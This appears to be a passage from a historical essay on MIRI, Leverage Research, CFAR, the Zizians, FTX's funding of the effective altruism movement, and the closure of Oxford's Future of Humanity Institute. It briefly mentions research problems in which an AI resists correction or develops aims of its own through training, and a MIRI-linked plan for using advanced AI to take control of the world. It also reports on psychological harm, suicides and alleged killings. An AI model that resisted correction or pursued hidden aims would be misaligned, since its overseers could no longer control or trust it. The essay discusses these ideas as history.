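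In 2023, Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive and Soares became its president. MIRI's new strategy, published in January 2024, put policy and public communication first and aimed for an international agreement to stop work on smarter-than-human AI. A reader commenting on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised its humility but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving the problem could do such different work. MIRI set up a team to study how governments might enforce a halt. Its agent foundations researchers, who had continued MIRI's earlier mathematical work, left that year.

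Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by training them rather than designing their inner workings, so nobody can choose what a system will end up wanting. In their view, it will want something slightly odd, as people who evolved to seek calories now enjoy artificial sweeteners, and a superintelligence with odd wants would have no use for us. They want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful computer chips of 2024. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, objected that they rely too much on the comparison with evolution, since people who train an AI can watch the results and correct them. He also thought they assumed a sudden jump in ability without arguing for it.

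The proposal became practical because the leading systems came to need vast data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and governments can count. Muehlhauser could not have foreseen this. The limit of eight is so low because researchers keep finding ways to train systems with less computing power, so the number of computers to watch will grow.

In December 2025 MIRI began its first fundraising campaign in six years, with a target of $6 million. As of late 2026, it argues that governments should stop the race to build superintelligence by treaty, because nobody knows how to make it safe. But MIRI has not entirely given up its older hope. In 2018 Soares wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI causing human extinction. He and Yudkowsky now hope that a halt would give people time to become more intelligent by biological means and then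 try again.

### Why the theory did not arrive

The difficulty of the problem only partly explains MIRI's record. MIRI's researchers were plainly capable of difficult mathematics, and nobody with more money or other methods has produced a reliable way to control a superintelligence either, so the problem may well have been too hard to solve. But hard problems usually yield useful partial results. Medical researchers, for example, have learnt to treat many cancers without finding a cure for cancer. MIRI chose problems whose solutions would have little use until many other problems were solved, and it judged its progress mainly by whether its own researchers felt less confused.

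MIRI's all-or-nothing view encouraged it to put aside work on making current systems safer. If one machine will decide everything, making today's systems a little safer looks like a distraction. Soares gave a more technical reason in 2018. He thought that even after major progress on such work, a powerful AI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque for anyone to make safe in practice. The all-or-nothing view also made secrecy look prudent. Karnofsky's warning about feedback applies especially to the years after 2017, when MIRI gave up much of the outside criticism it had been getting. It applies less well to the years before, when MIRI published its agenda, held workshops with outsiders and received a serious expert review, but logical induction still did not lead to a method.

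Machine learning best explains the timing. When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, it was still reasonable to plan for an AI that reasoned by explicit proofs. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 was writing fluent text after training on a large part of the internet, and nobody could state its goals or beliefs as formulas. MIRI had drawn up a separate research agenda for machine learning in 2016, but put little effort into it after 2017. In 2021 it offered prizes for stories annotated with the characters' thoughts, which might teach a language model to show its reasoning. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes the end of that project in 2024 to changed priorities and limited engagement. In 2018 MIRI had set out to replace the foundations of machine learning shortly before the technology became highly successful, so even a complete solution might have come too late for any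 company to adopt it.

MIRI's defenders can answer that this shows bad luck more than bad judgement. Nobody in 2013 knew which kind of AI would succeed, and a small charity could sensibly back an approach that larger organisations ignored. They can also point to problems that MIRI stated early and other researchers took up. One is corrigibility, or building an AI that does not resist correction. Another is the danger Soares illustrated with ice cream, that training may produce a system with aims of its own. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, among them Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, gave that danger its standard technical description. Researchers can now test trained models for it because the idea was published and concerned the systems that engineers were building.

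## World-saving stakes inside small groups

MIRI's decision to keep its research private also changed what it was like to work there. Some researchers welcomed the secrecy, but Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, found it frightening. In 2021 she compared her time there with events at Leverage Research, a nearby organisation where some staff had come to fear demons. Both organisations aimed to save the world, but small, intense workplaces often go wrong without any such aim, so it takes some care to tell whether the aim contributed to the harm.

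If the members of a small group believe that the future of humanity depends on their work and that hardly anyone else can do it, an evening off or an afternoon spent answering a sceptic can seem like a loss to the world. Limits on working hours, privacy and room for dissent can start to look like luxuries. Members may see less of old friends, who don't understand why the work matters so much, and so lose the people best placed to notice that something is wrong. Anyone who doubts the plan may risk losing their job, home and friends at once.

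Many people who believe AI may end the world live ordinary lives, so the belief alone can't be enough to cause harm. If this mechanism is right, the harm should be worst where members also live, work and seek help inside the group, and much milder where they share the belief but keep other ties.

### Leverage's plan to remake people first

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011, and its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. They wanted to improve the world as effectively as they could. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021) collected basic facts that people around the organisation had known for years but nobody had put together in public. Zoe Curzi, a former member, then published an account of her time there, which LessWrong readers discussed under *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021).

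Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, quotes Curzi's main passages. Curzi wrote that Leverage's strategy for saving the world relied on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". Taylor adds that the plan included taking over the world. Within a few months of Curzi's joining, a supervisor told Curzi that Anders might be the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. Yudkowsky had wanted to build a better mind from scratch, whereas Leverage hoped to improve its members' minds, so its members were both researchers and experimental subjects.

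*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Ozy Brennan, 2025) gives the fullest description of the methods. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups, including some of Brennan's former partners. Brennan therefore had unusual access but was also very close to the subject.

Leverage's researchers began with Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. In "charting", they drew a diagram of someone's mental processes to find the source of a problem. In "belief reporting", people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. This was dangerous because people acted on the results. Someone irritated with a partner might report not loving them, treat this as a discovery and end the relationship.

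When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers tried bodywork and other practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously notices. This is somewhat plausible, since people often pick up moods and habits from one another. The researchers called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many gradually became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the unconscious. Brennan reports that even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. Eventually factions fought one another with rituals.

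Members also "debugged" one another, talking each other through whatever was holding them back. According to Curzi, trainers did this deep psychological work with people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about, and mostly with people below them in the hierarchy. Therapists normally treat strangers, partly so that a patient can disagree without losing anything else. A Leverage member who rejected a trainer's theory of her mind might be contradicting her housemate and the person who decided her funding. Curzi wrote that Leverage was very good at convincing her she was wrong, and that she needed years to trust herself again. She also described overbooked calendars, shifting standards and an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation after leaving.

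Leverage fits the proposed mechanism closely. It provided meals, transport and housing, and handled its researchers' post. When debugging brought on a mental health crisis, it looked after the person. This seemed kind to Brennan, but some people who left Leverage found they were helpless outside it. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not see what was happening in the others.

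Everyone at Leverage worked under the same grand plan, but the results varied between groups. Some research groups stayed more or less normal to the end, including one that helped start the cryptocurrency Reserve. The worst groups spent their days on debugging. Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks brought on by her own sessions.

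The original organisation broke up in 2019. A former member told Taylor that Anders deserved credit for ending it once he realised he was in over his head, because this stopped much of the harm from getting worse. The smaller organisation that kept the name says in *About Leverage Research* that it restructured to learn from the first version and address some of the problems that led to its break-up. It introduced set working hours, clear reporting lines, a narrower purpose and a separation between work and private life. In October 2021 Anders discussed the subject with Anna Salamon, who had led the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and a transcript was published. A former head of operations defended the original attempt in a long essay that December.

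Leverage conceded a good deal by adopting the reforms, which restored ordinary limits that the old organisation had lacked. It now studies the history of science, but it also distributes the introspection methods it developed between 2011 and 2019 so that outside researchers can test them. Its members had reorganised their lives around these methods before anyone outside could check them.

### A researcher's account of MIRI and CFAR

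Taylor joined MIRI in 2015, turning down a better-paid job at Google because she thought research on AI safety mattered more. She enjoyed the mathematics and made lasting friends. People already openly worried that MIRI was a cult, but she saw nothing wrong with an unusual belief if it was reasonable.

In her account, the atmosphere changed in 2017, when leaders at MIRI and CFAR became convinced that human-level AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI told its researchers not to even ask one another what they were working on. Colleagues pressed her to accept that AI was near and that she was endangering the world by talking about it openly, even in the abstract. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying a real discussion might make it come sooner. She came to believe that solving the problem was uniquely her job, and she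 lost touch with old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work was so important.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months. While ill, she believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with her mind. She asks whether this should surprise anyone, after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post could destroy the world.

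The striking resemblance is weak evidence about the cause, because people who lose contact with reality often build their fears out of whatever surrounds them. A religious community might have given Taylor a religious delusion. The secrecy did harm in a simpler way, because Taylor could not freely discuss MIRI or its limits on speech and so had trouble finding anyone who could tell her whether those limits made sense.

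Taylor also reported debugging at CFAR, which taught workshops on clearer thinking and had grown out of MIRI. She once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. According to Taylor, Salamon did much of the debugging while head of CFAR, and staff sometimes mixed it with conversations about who should stay in the organisation. Salamon replied that some people did have the Musk plan, but people who did not change were usually accepted.

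The psychiatrist and rationalist writer Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the most important cause. Taylor had counted at least three other people in the immediate circle who had been hospitalized for mental illness, at least two of whom had done some work for MIRI. Alexander wrote that most, and perhaps all, of the people affected belonged either to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier, or to one around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. He alleged that Vassar's circle made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, urged them to take large amounts of drugs and discouraged them from seeking treatment. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this, and later noted that Vassar disagreed with him. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor (2021) also disputed his account of her breakdown. She observed that readers' votes had taken her original post from above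 200 points down to 61, while Alexander's comment had reached 382.

Many readers evidently found Alexander's explanation more convincing, but the two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Taylor mentioned the drugs and wrote that she had tried to form a splinter group that year. Alexander thought that Vassar's circle had recruited from the social network around MIRI and CFAR. A researcher who feared that her own thoughts were dangerous might well have been easier to draw into such a circle and more at risk from psychedelics. Nobody has the medical records or the comparison group needed to separate these causes.

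Other replies disputed the facts. A pseudonymous commenter claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR and had not listened to Vassar's ideas had suffered psychotic episodes. Someone with inside knowledge of CFAR replied that they could not tell who the commenter meant. One former employee reported that their friendships and family ties outside the community had grown stronger during their years at CFAR, the opposite of what had happened to Taylor. Another commenter, who had worked for both organisations and had not much enjoyed either, was confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, and of a different kind.

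The concessions from inside the organisations were limited. Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting her memories, and he was sorry that things had gone badly for her. But he corrected her description of MIRI's plan, in which a small group might use an advanced AI to take control of the world. He said that the group need not be MIRI and that this was an example rather than a fixed plan. A participant who knew CFAR well also agreed that it had served largely as a hiring ground for MIRI for a few years. For some people, then, a workshop where they talked about their weaknesses could also affect their chances of a job.

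Taylor did not want anyone to single out MIRI. She thought normal companies often damage their employees too, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

### The people known as Zizians

LaSota had been part of the same community. According to Taylor, the group around LaSota split off because its members thought CFAR was corrupt. Outsiders call them Zizians. In court filings, LaSota's lawyers have rejected the name and denied that she and the others formed a cult.

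Before the deaths that made the group notorious, its members had been participants in the wider community and then hostile critics of it. In 2019 LaSota and several others came masked to a CFAR event at a camp and handed out pamphlets attacking CFAR and MIRI. The camp's administrators, not CFAR's staff, called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. A CFAR executive had previously called the police about the group. Taylor first heard that someone connected with CFAR had falsely reported a gun. She thought the protest had been needlessly risky, but the arrests made her more afraid of what might happen to other critics. Brennan's interviewees say the group's members cut themselves off from former friends and disappeared from the internet for months.

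Taylor also linked two suicides in the Berkeley community to this split and to scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of being a bad person. Suicide rarely has one cause, and her account cannot establish what part the group played.

*Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (Associated Press, 2026) links the Zizians to six deaths. In 2022 a member died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, who survived. At the end of that year Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025. Three days later, David Maland, a border patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shoot-out in Vermont.

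Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of opening fire on the border agents and are seeking the death penalty. She has pleaded not guilty. In July 2026 her lawyers complained that they had received only limited evidence after 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). They worried that officers might have deleted, or might still delete, recordings from their personal phones. At the end of September the court held its first hearing in more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

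In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. The county's chief prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, said he was "very certain" that she had been in the house and had arranged the deaths, but he did not claim to know who had fired the gun or who had helped her (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Zajko had already written in a letter to the press, "I didn't murder my parents."

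In California, two people await trial over the 2022 attack on Lind, and prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with killing him in 2025. Snyder has pleaded not guilty.

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. They face trespassing, weapons and drug charges. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that none of the group's criminal cases had gone to trial and that the court had postponed the Maryland trial until June. Blank left jail on bail that month on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker, according to The Independent's *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out*. LaSota also faces a federal gun prosecution and will represent herself, Fenton (2026) reported that November in *Alleged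 Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

### Beliefs, and what people do all day

Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary and look for the cause in isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups. Brennan argues the same about the Zizians, attributing their violence to an unusual version of decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions) in which people should always escalate when threatened.

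The idea is reasonable at its core. If others can predict that someone will fight back no matter what, they gain nothing by threatening that person and will usually leave them alone. But this deters only people who can make the prediction. A stranger who has never heard of the theory won't be deterred, and the person committed to fighting then suffers all the harm of the fight without any benefit.

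This explanation of the deaths is much less secure than Brennan makes it sound. Brennan concedes that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because there are no former members to interview, but a paragraph later calls the evidence for this explanation "unequivocal". The courts have not decided who committed the killings, let alone why. Brennan's best argument is that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, so no leader could have controlled his daily life. If a court convicts him, his case will also count against the mechanism proposed here, which depends on living inside a group.

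Brennan traces the appeal of such groups to the Sequences, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky around which the community formed. Readers may come away believing that an art of thinking better exists, can solve all their problems and will admit them to the small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan describes Yudkowsky as uninvolved in organising the community and surrounded by people who disagree with him, and doesn't accuse him of wanting to run a cult. But some newcomers want an authority to remake them and give them a part in the great plan. They are disappointed to find ordinary people with a few useful techniques, and a smaller group may then offer them what they wanted.

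Two virtues that rationalists admire add to the risk. Taking ideas seriously means acting on everything a belief implies, and agency means pursuing goals even when this requires breaking the usual rules. These habits served rationalists well when they worried about COVID-19 and AI earlier than most people. But they also remove the protection of ordinary conduct, whose results are well known because many people have tried it. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists who distrust the usual experts still "outsource their thinking to others". Such followers have given up society's ways of catching errors without replacing them with independent judgement.

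Brennan got the most useful clue from asking what people did all day. Members of the troubled groups remembered ten-hour conversations about one another's motives, including whether eating the last chip showed a willingness to betray one's comrades. In the groups that turned out well, people had learned to drive, found programming jobs and written essays. Brennan's comparison also includes Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members accused its leader of abuse.

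| Group | What members thought was at stake | Main activity | Outcome, according to Brennan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage's psychology groups | The future of the world | Long debugging sessions | Lasting distress and fear of demons |
| Leverage's cryptocurrency group | The future of the world | Launching Reserve | More functional |
| CFAR | The future of the world | Workshops, and tests on volunteers lasting about an hour | Better than Leverage, though Taylor found many of the same problems |
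| Benton House, the first rationalist group house | The future of the world | Learning to program, games | Functional |
| Black Lotus | Mainly personal freedom | Building a camp, dissecting people's motives | Great harm to some, real achievement for others |

The table counts against a theory that blames high stakes alone. The first four groups all had high stakes but fared very differently, and Black Lotus did harm without a plan to save the world. What the groups spent their time doing matches the outcomes better. A programmer finds out whether the program runs, but two people analysing each other's hidden motives may never find out whether they are right. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Brennan looked back at groups whose outcomes were already known. Causation may also run the other way, with people talking about their relationships for ten hours because their group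 is already falling apart.

High stakes may still explain why such conversations went on so long. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it, but many people don't have the skills to work on AI safety. Someone who believes that depression or procrastination is keeping them from helping to prevent extinction has an unusually strong reason to try anything that might fix it. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians said the stakes could make people lose their sense of proportion, so that an argument over washing up and a gunfight with the police might feel equally grave.

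### Rival explanations and the missing rate

Brennan describes many members of the troubled groups as already mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or unable to afford rent in the San Francisco area. Transgender people were particularly likely to join, often because their families had cut them off and the group accepted them. Mike Blume was also depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, but he got himself out of bed by reflecting that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He recovered and became a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health. The same kind of belief that frightened Taylor seems to have helped Blume, at least for a while, though he thinks he would eventually have burned out on it.

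Vulnerability probably matters most when something has already gone wrong. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave. This also explains how shared housing could be harmless at Benton House and damaging at Leverage. Leaving is much harder when an employer also provides housing, therapy and a social life than when residents have jobs and friends outside the house.

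Drugs plausibly caused some of the breakdowns, including Taylor's, but they don't explain the arguments over groceries and demons at Leverage well. Leaders matter more in some cases than in others. Brennan thinks Black Lotus would have been fine without its leader, though even the leader did some good. Another member had been stuck in a dead-end job for years until the leader put him in charge of building the camp, where he discovered he could run a team of a dozen people. At Leverage, by contrast, the damage spread through the research groups from below, even though members revered Anders.

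Rationalists may also differ from other people before they join anything. Brennan has suggested elsewhere that the movement attracts people who distrust authority and enjoy knowing secrets, as groups interested in astrology or UFOs do. If so, some of them would have ended up in strange groups anyway. San Francisco has many organisations unrelated to AI that are devoted to intense self-examination, and Taylor points out that the city's technology start-ups often resemble cults too.

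Nobody knows how often this happens. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025) calls the movement a "breeding ground" for cult-like groups, while one of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Neither claim is based on a measured rate. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed nobody, and chose interviewees for their connections to such groups. Taylor counted four cases of illness, including her own, which would be alarming in a circle of 50 people and much less so in a circle of 1,000, but there is no agreement on who belonged to the circle. Most rationalists never joined a group of this kind, and Brennan describes the community as a whole as "remarkably functional".

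People can take precautions without knowing the rate. Brennan advises them to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends outside the movement and to choose projects that can visibly fail. Brennan also suggests that rationalists agree on a few things nobody should do, such as murder, even for what seems a very good reason. Most of these precautions place little burden on an organisation, even if its beliefs about the end of the world are correct.

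## Rich patrons and host institutions

Brennan's advice not to rely on one group for everything would suit organisations as well as people, but few of the projects in this history could follow it. The Singularity Institute and the early Seasteading Institute depended on a few rich people because they had almost nothing to sell and because universities and public funders rarely took their subjects seriously. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also depended on its university, which employed its staff and made it more respectable.

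### Waiting for the millionaires

In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky thought private foundations might be the best source of money at first, but that Silicon Valley millionaires would probably supply most of it in the long term. He didn't count on the middle class, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their funds from a few large donors. *Plan in Advance*, written by someone on the Extropians list in the 1990s, called for complete plans to be ready for every budget from $100,000 to $10 billion, in case a rich person, perhaps "that Netscape guy", took up the cause.

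The Extropy Institute never had such a backer. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More recalled that he and another graduate student had started it with no money, which was "not the best way to start an organization". The movement's offshoots received millions from Silicon Valley, but only later. The institute lasted about fifteen years on members' fees, so no single donor could have closed it by losing interest, but it could never afford anything ambitious.

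The Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in February 2005. By December it had a patron in Peter Thiel, who had made his first fortune from the payments company PayPal and led a drive to match $100,000 in donations. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* treats this as the start of many years of support. Thiel pledged $3.5 million for de Grey's research on ageing in 2006 and funded the launch of the Seasteading Institute in 2008. He helped sustain three very different projects that would have struggled to get funding from a committee.

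Thiel could also change his mind. In January 2017, the month the seasteaders signed their agreement with French Polynesia, he told the New York Times that floating cities were not quite feasible as engineering and still very far off. Six years later, in a speech at the Oxford Union, he criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for becoming afraid of technology. Neither institute closed, because both had found other money. The seasteaders had turned to crowdfunding and cryptocurrency, and MIRI had found Open Philanthropy and several cryptocurrency donors. For a few months in 2022, it looked as though there would be more money than anyone could use.

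### Nine months of the Future Fund

The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As a student he had met William MacAskill, who encouraged him to earn a lot and give it away. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It aimed to distribute at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It had committed about $132 million by the end of June and about $160 million by September.

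In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the movement was a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", and compares the Future Fund's list of projects with the goals of the Extropians. Both traditions include refuges for surviving a catastrophe, prediction markets and new cities with their own laws. Gleiberman also points to the financial interests of the movement's funders, many of whom had invested in AI, biotechnology or cryptocurrency. But the shared goals are weak evidence that the movement was hiding transhumanist aims, since the fund published its list and invited anyone to apply. The fund's goals also included preventing pandemics, which people can support without wanting to become posthuman.

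*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter on the Future of Humanity Institute, describes a "delirious summer" when every other person in the institute's building seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. The philosopher Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who held back.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they were promised grants now had no income to cover their costs. Charities that had already been paid could have to return money they had spent on salaries, because American courts can reclaim gifts that a company made shortly before going bankrupt, so that creditors share the loss more fairly. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several of the movement's main organisations,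 agreed in 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also announced that those organisations would become independent of it. Open Philanthropy offered to consider applications from grantees who had lost their funding, which left many of them dependent on the one large donor that remained.

In 2018 about half the staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, quit over his management and handling of risk. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that several of them had warned leading effective altruists that he was dishonest and reckless. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Both reports can be true, because someone can be warned that a man is dishonest without knowing that he is taking customers' deposits. Professional investors with better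 access to FTX's accounts were fooled too. But the movement had more reason than they did to take the warnings seriously, because investors mainly risk their money, while a movement that presents a donor as its model also risks its reputation.

### A taste for doubling the stakes

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX had secretly let Alameda draw on customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing when customers tried to withdraw their money. Bankman-Fried denies that he meant to defraud anyone and maintains that FTX was solvent. The bankruptcy estate recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts were worth in dollars in November 2022, but repayment doesn't refute the charge that he used their money without permission.

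Many people have connected Bankman-Fried's crime with his philosophy. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. The reasoning is the same as in Yudkowsky's navigation rule. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so a player who cares only about expected value should always continue. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but nearly all of it lies in a future with 1,024 Earths, and the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840.

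Most people would stop because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that this hardly applies to someone who gives the money away, since the world's problems can absorb billions. If so, a philanthropist should accept risks that would be foolish for a person saving for retirement. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial that he had spoken of a similar coin toss and that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his utilitarian ethics. She had a reason to help the prosecution, since she had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence. But her account of the coin toss agrees with what he had told Cowen publicly eighteen months earlier, when he had no reason to invent it.

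There is also a good case that Bankman-Fried committed ordinary fraud. Owners of failing brokerages have often covered their losses with clients' money, hoping to put it back before anyone noticed, and most did so without a theory of ethics to justify it. An owner who keeps the winnings and passes the losses to customers has a selfish reason to gamble too. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed with a Vox reporter that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, though he later said he had meant the empty gestures that companies make to look good. The Future Fund committed $160 million, about 2 per cent of the missing sum. Much more went on investments, loans, property and politics. A sincere altruist might have made those investments to give more later, so the spending isn't conclusive evidence of his motives.

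The judge mentioned the coin toss when he explained the sentence, but he also concluded that Bankman-Fried had known he was committing a crime and had misjudged his chances of getting caught. The philosophy probably made it easier for him to take enormous risks and feel justified. It is much less likely that the philosophy gave him the idea of using other people's money, or that he would have run an honest exchange without it. It was also not very utopian, because he needed only a rule for adding up outcomes and no particular picture of the future.

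### Nineteen years at Oxford

According to Ough, the scandal also embarrassed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was already in trouble. Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had given the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. The institute's goal was ambitious, but it proposed to study the future rather than build it. On its first website, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

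In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Sandberg (2024) counts 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters produced in less than two years by three researchers and a director. The institute did some of its work mainly for the income, including a study of the ethics of human enhancement for the European Union and, later, a project with the reinsurance company Amlin on what might happen if every insurer relied on the same faulty models. The researchers preferred to find important subjects that other academics ignored, show that progress was possible, and then leave the subjects to others.

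Some people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that the chance of a mistake in a safety argument can be far larger than the risk it calculates. If physicists put the danger at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious error, we learn very little about the true risk from the calculated figure. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which grew out of a chapter on AI in a planned book about existential risk, reached a large public, as did Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which also influenced British policy. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, told Ough that much of the research there was of low quality. She said it might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk, because it treated AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers and neglected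 the institutions that produce them.

After *Superintelligence*, the institute no longer had to chase small grants. Its main backers up to 2016 had given a little over £4 million in total. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had yet received. The staff grew to about 40, and by Ough's account the institute became larger than its host faculty.

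Unconditional funding also gave the institute less reason to please its host. The faculty valued well-cited papers in leading journals, while the institute, according to a former assistant director, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute's staff complained that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after both the donor and the university had approved it. The faculty, in turn, complained that staff travelled without risk assessments and used the wrong email system. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty was left paying the monthly charges on a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel.

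In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. The institute negotiated occasional exceptions, but not enough to replace the people who left. Much of the £13.3 million went unspent, since a rich donor could fund researchers but only Oxford could employ them. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but the request was poorly received. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 and did well as an independent centre.

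Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but told Ough that it had set the institute back by about a year.

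### The email and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, had found an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In it Bostrom, then 23, defended blunt speech and gave as an example the sentence that black people are "more stupid" than white people, which he said he liked and thought true. He also used a racial slur to show how most people would hear that sentence. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, calling it "disgusting" and repudiating it completely. He added that unequal access to education, food and health care can cause differences in ability, and that he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence of eugenic thinking behind longtermism. Some of the institute's staff also disapproved of the apology.

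The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. But his staff had been without a director for months, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with them. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure from a university computer technician who wanted him to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

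Bostrom called the institute's closure "death by bureaucracy" in a statement to the Guardian that the Oxford Times reprinted. He said Oxford had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and denied that the email had played any part. In public, the university mentioned only a regular review of how it organises research. The dates support part of Oxford's account, since the freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced and about two years before FTX collapsed, so neither event can have caused it. But they may still have driven away allies who could have saved the institute.

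The institute's own conduct mattered more than Bostrom's phrase suggests. Sandberg admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics", misjudged how other parts of Oxford would read its messages, and failed to reorganise as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed it, wrote that being uncooperative had constantly done it serious harm. These failings did not require the faculty to block the institute for three years, and the faculty has never publicly explained why it did.

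The Global Priorities Institute, a sister organisation founded in 2018, worked on similar questions in a more conventional academic style. Ough noted that it had survived the same faculty, which suggested at the time that the Future of Humanity Institute's manners were to blame. Academic respectability may have helped the Global Priorities Institute for a while, but it closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason on its website. It had also relied on Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants of £2.4 million for its running costs.

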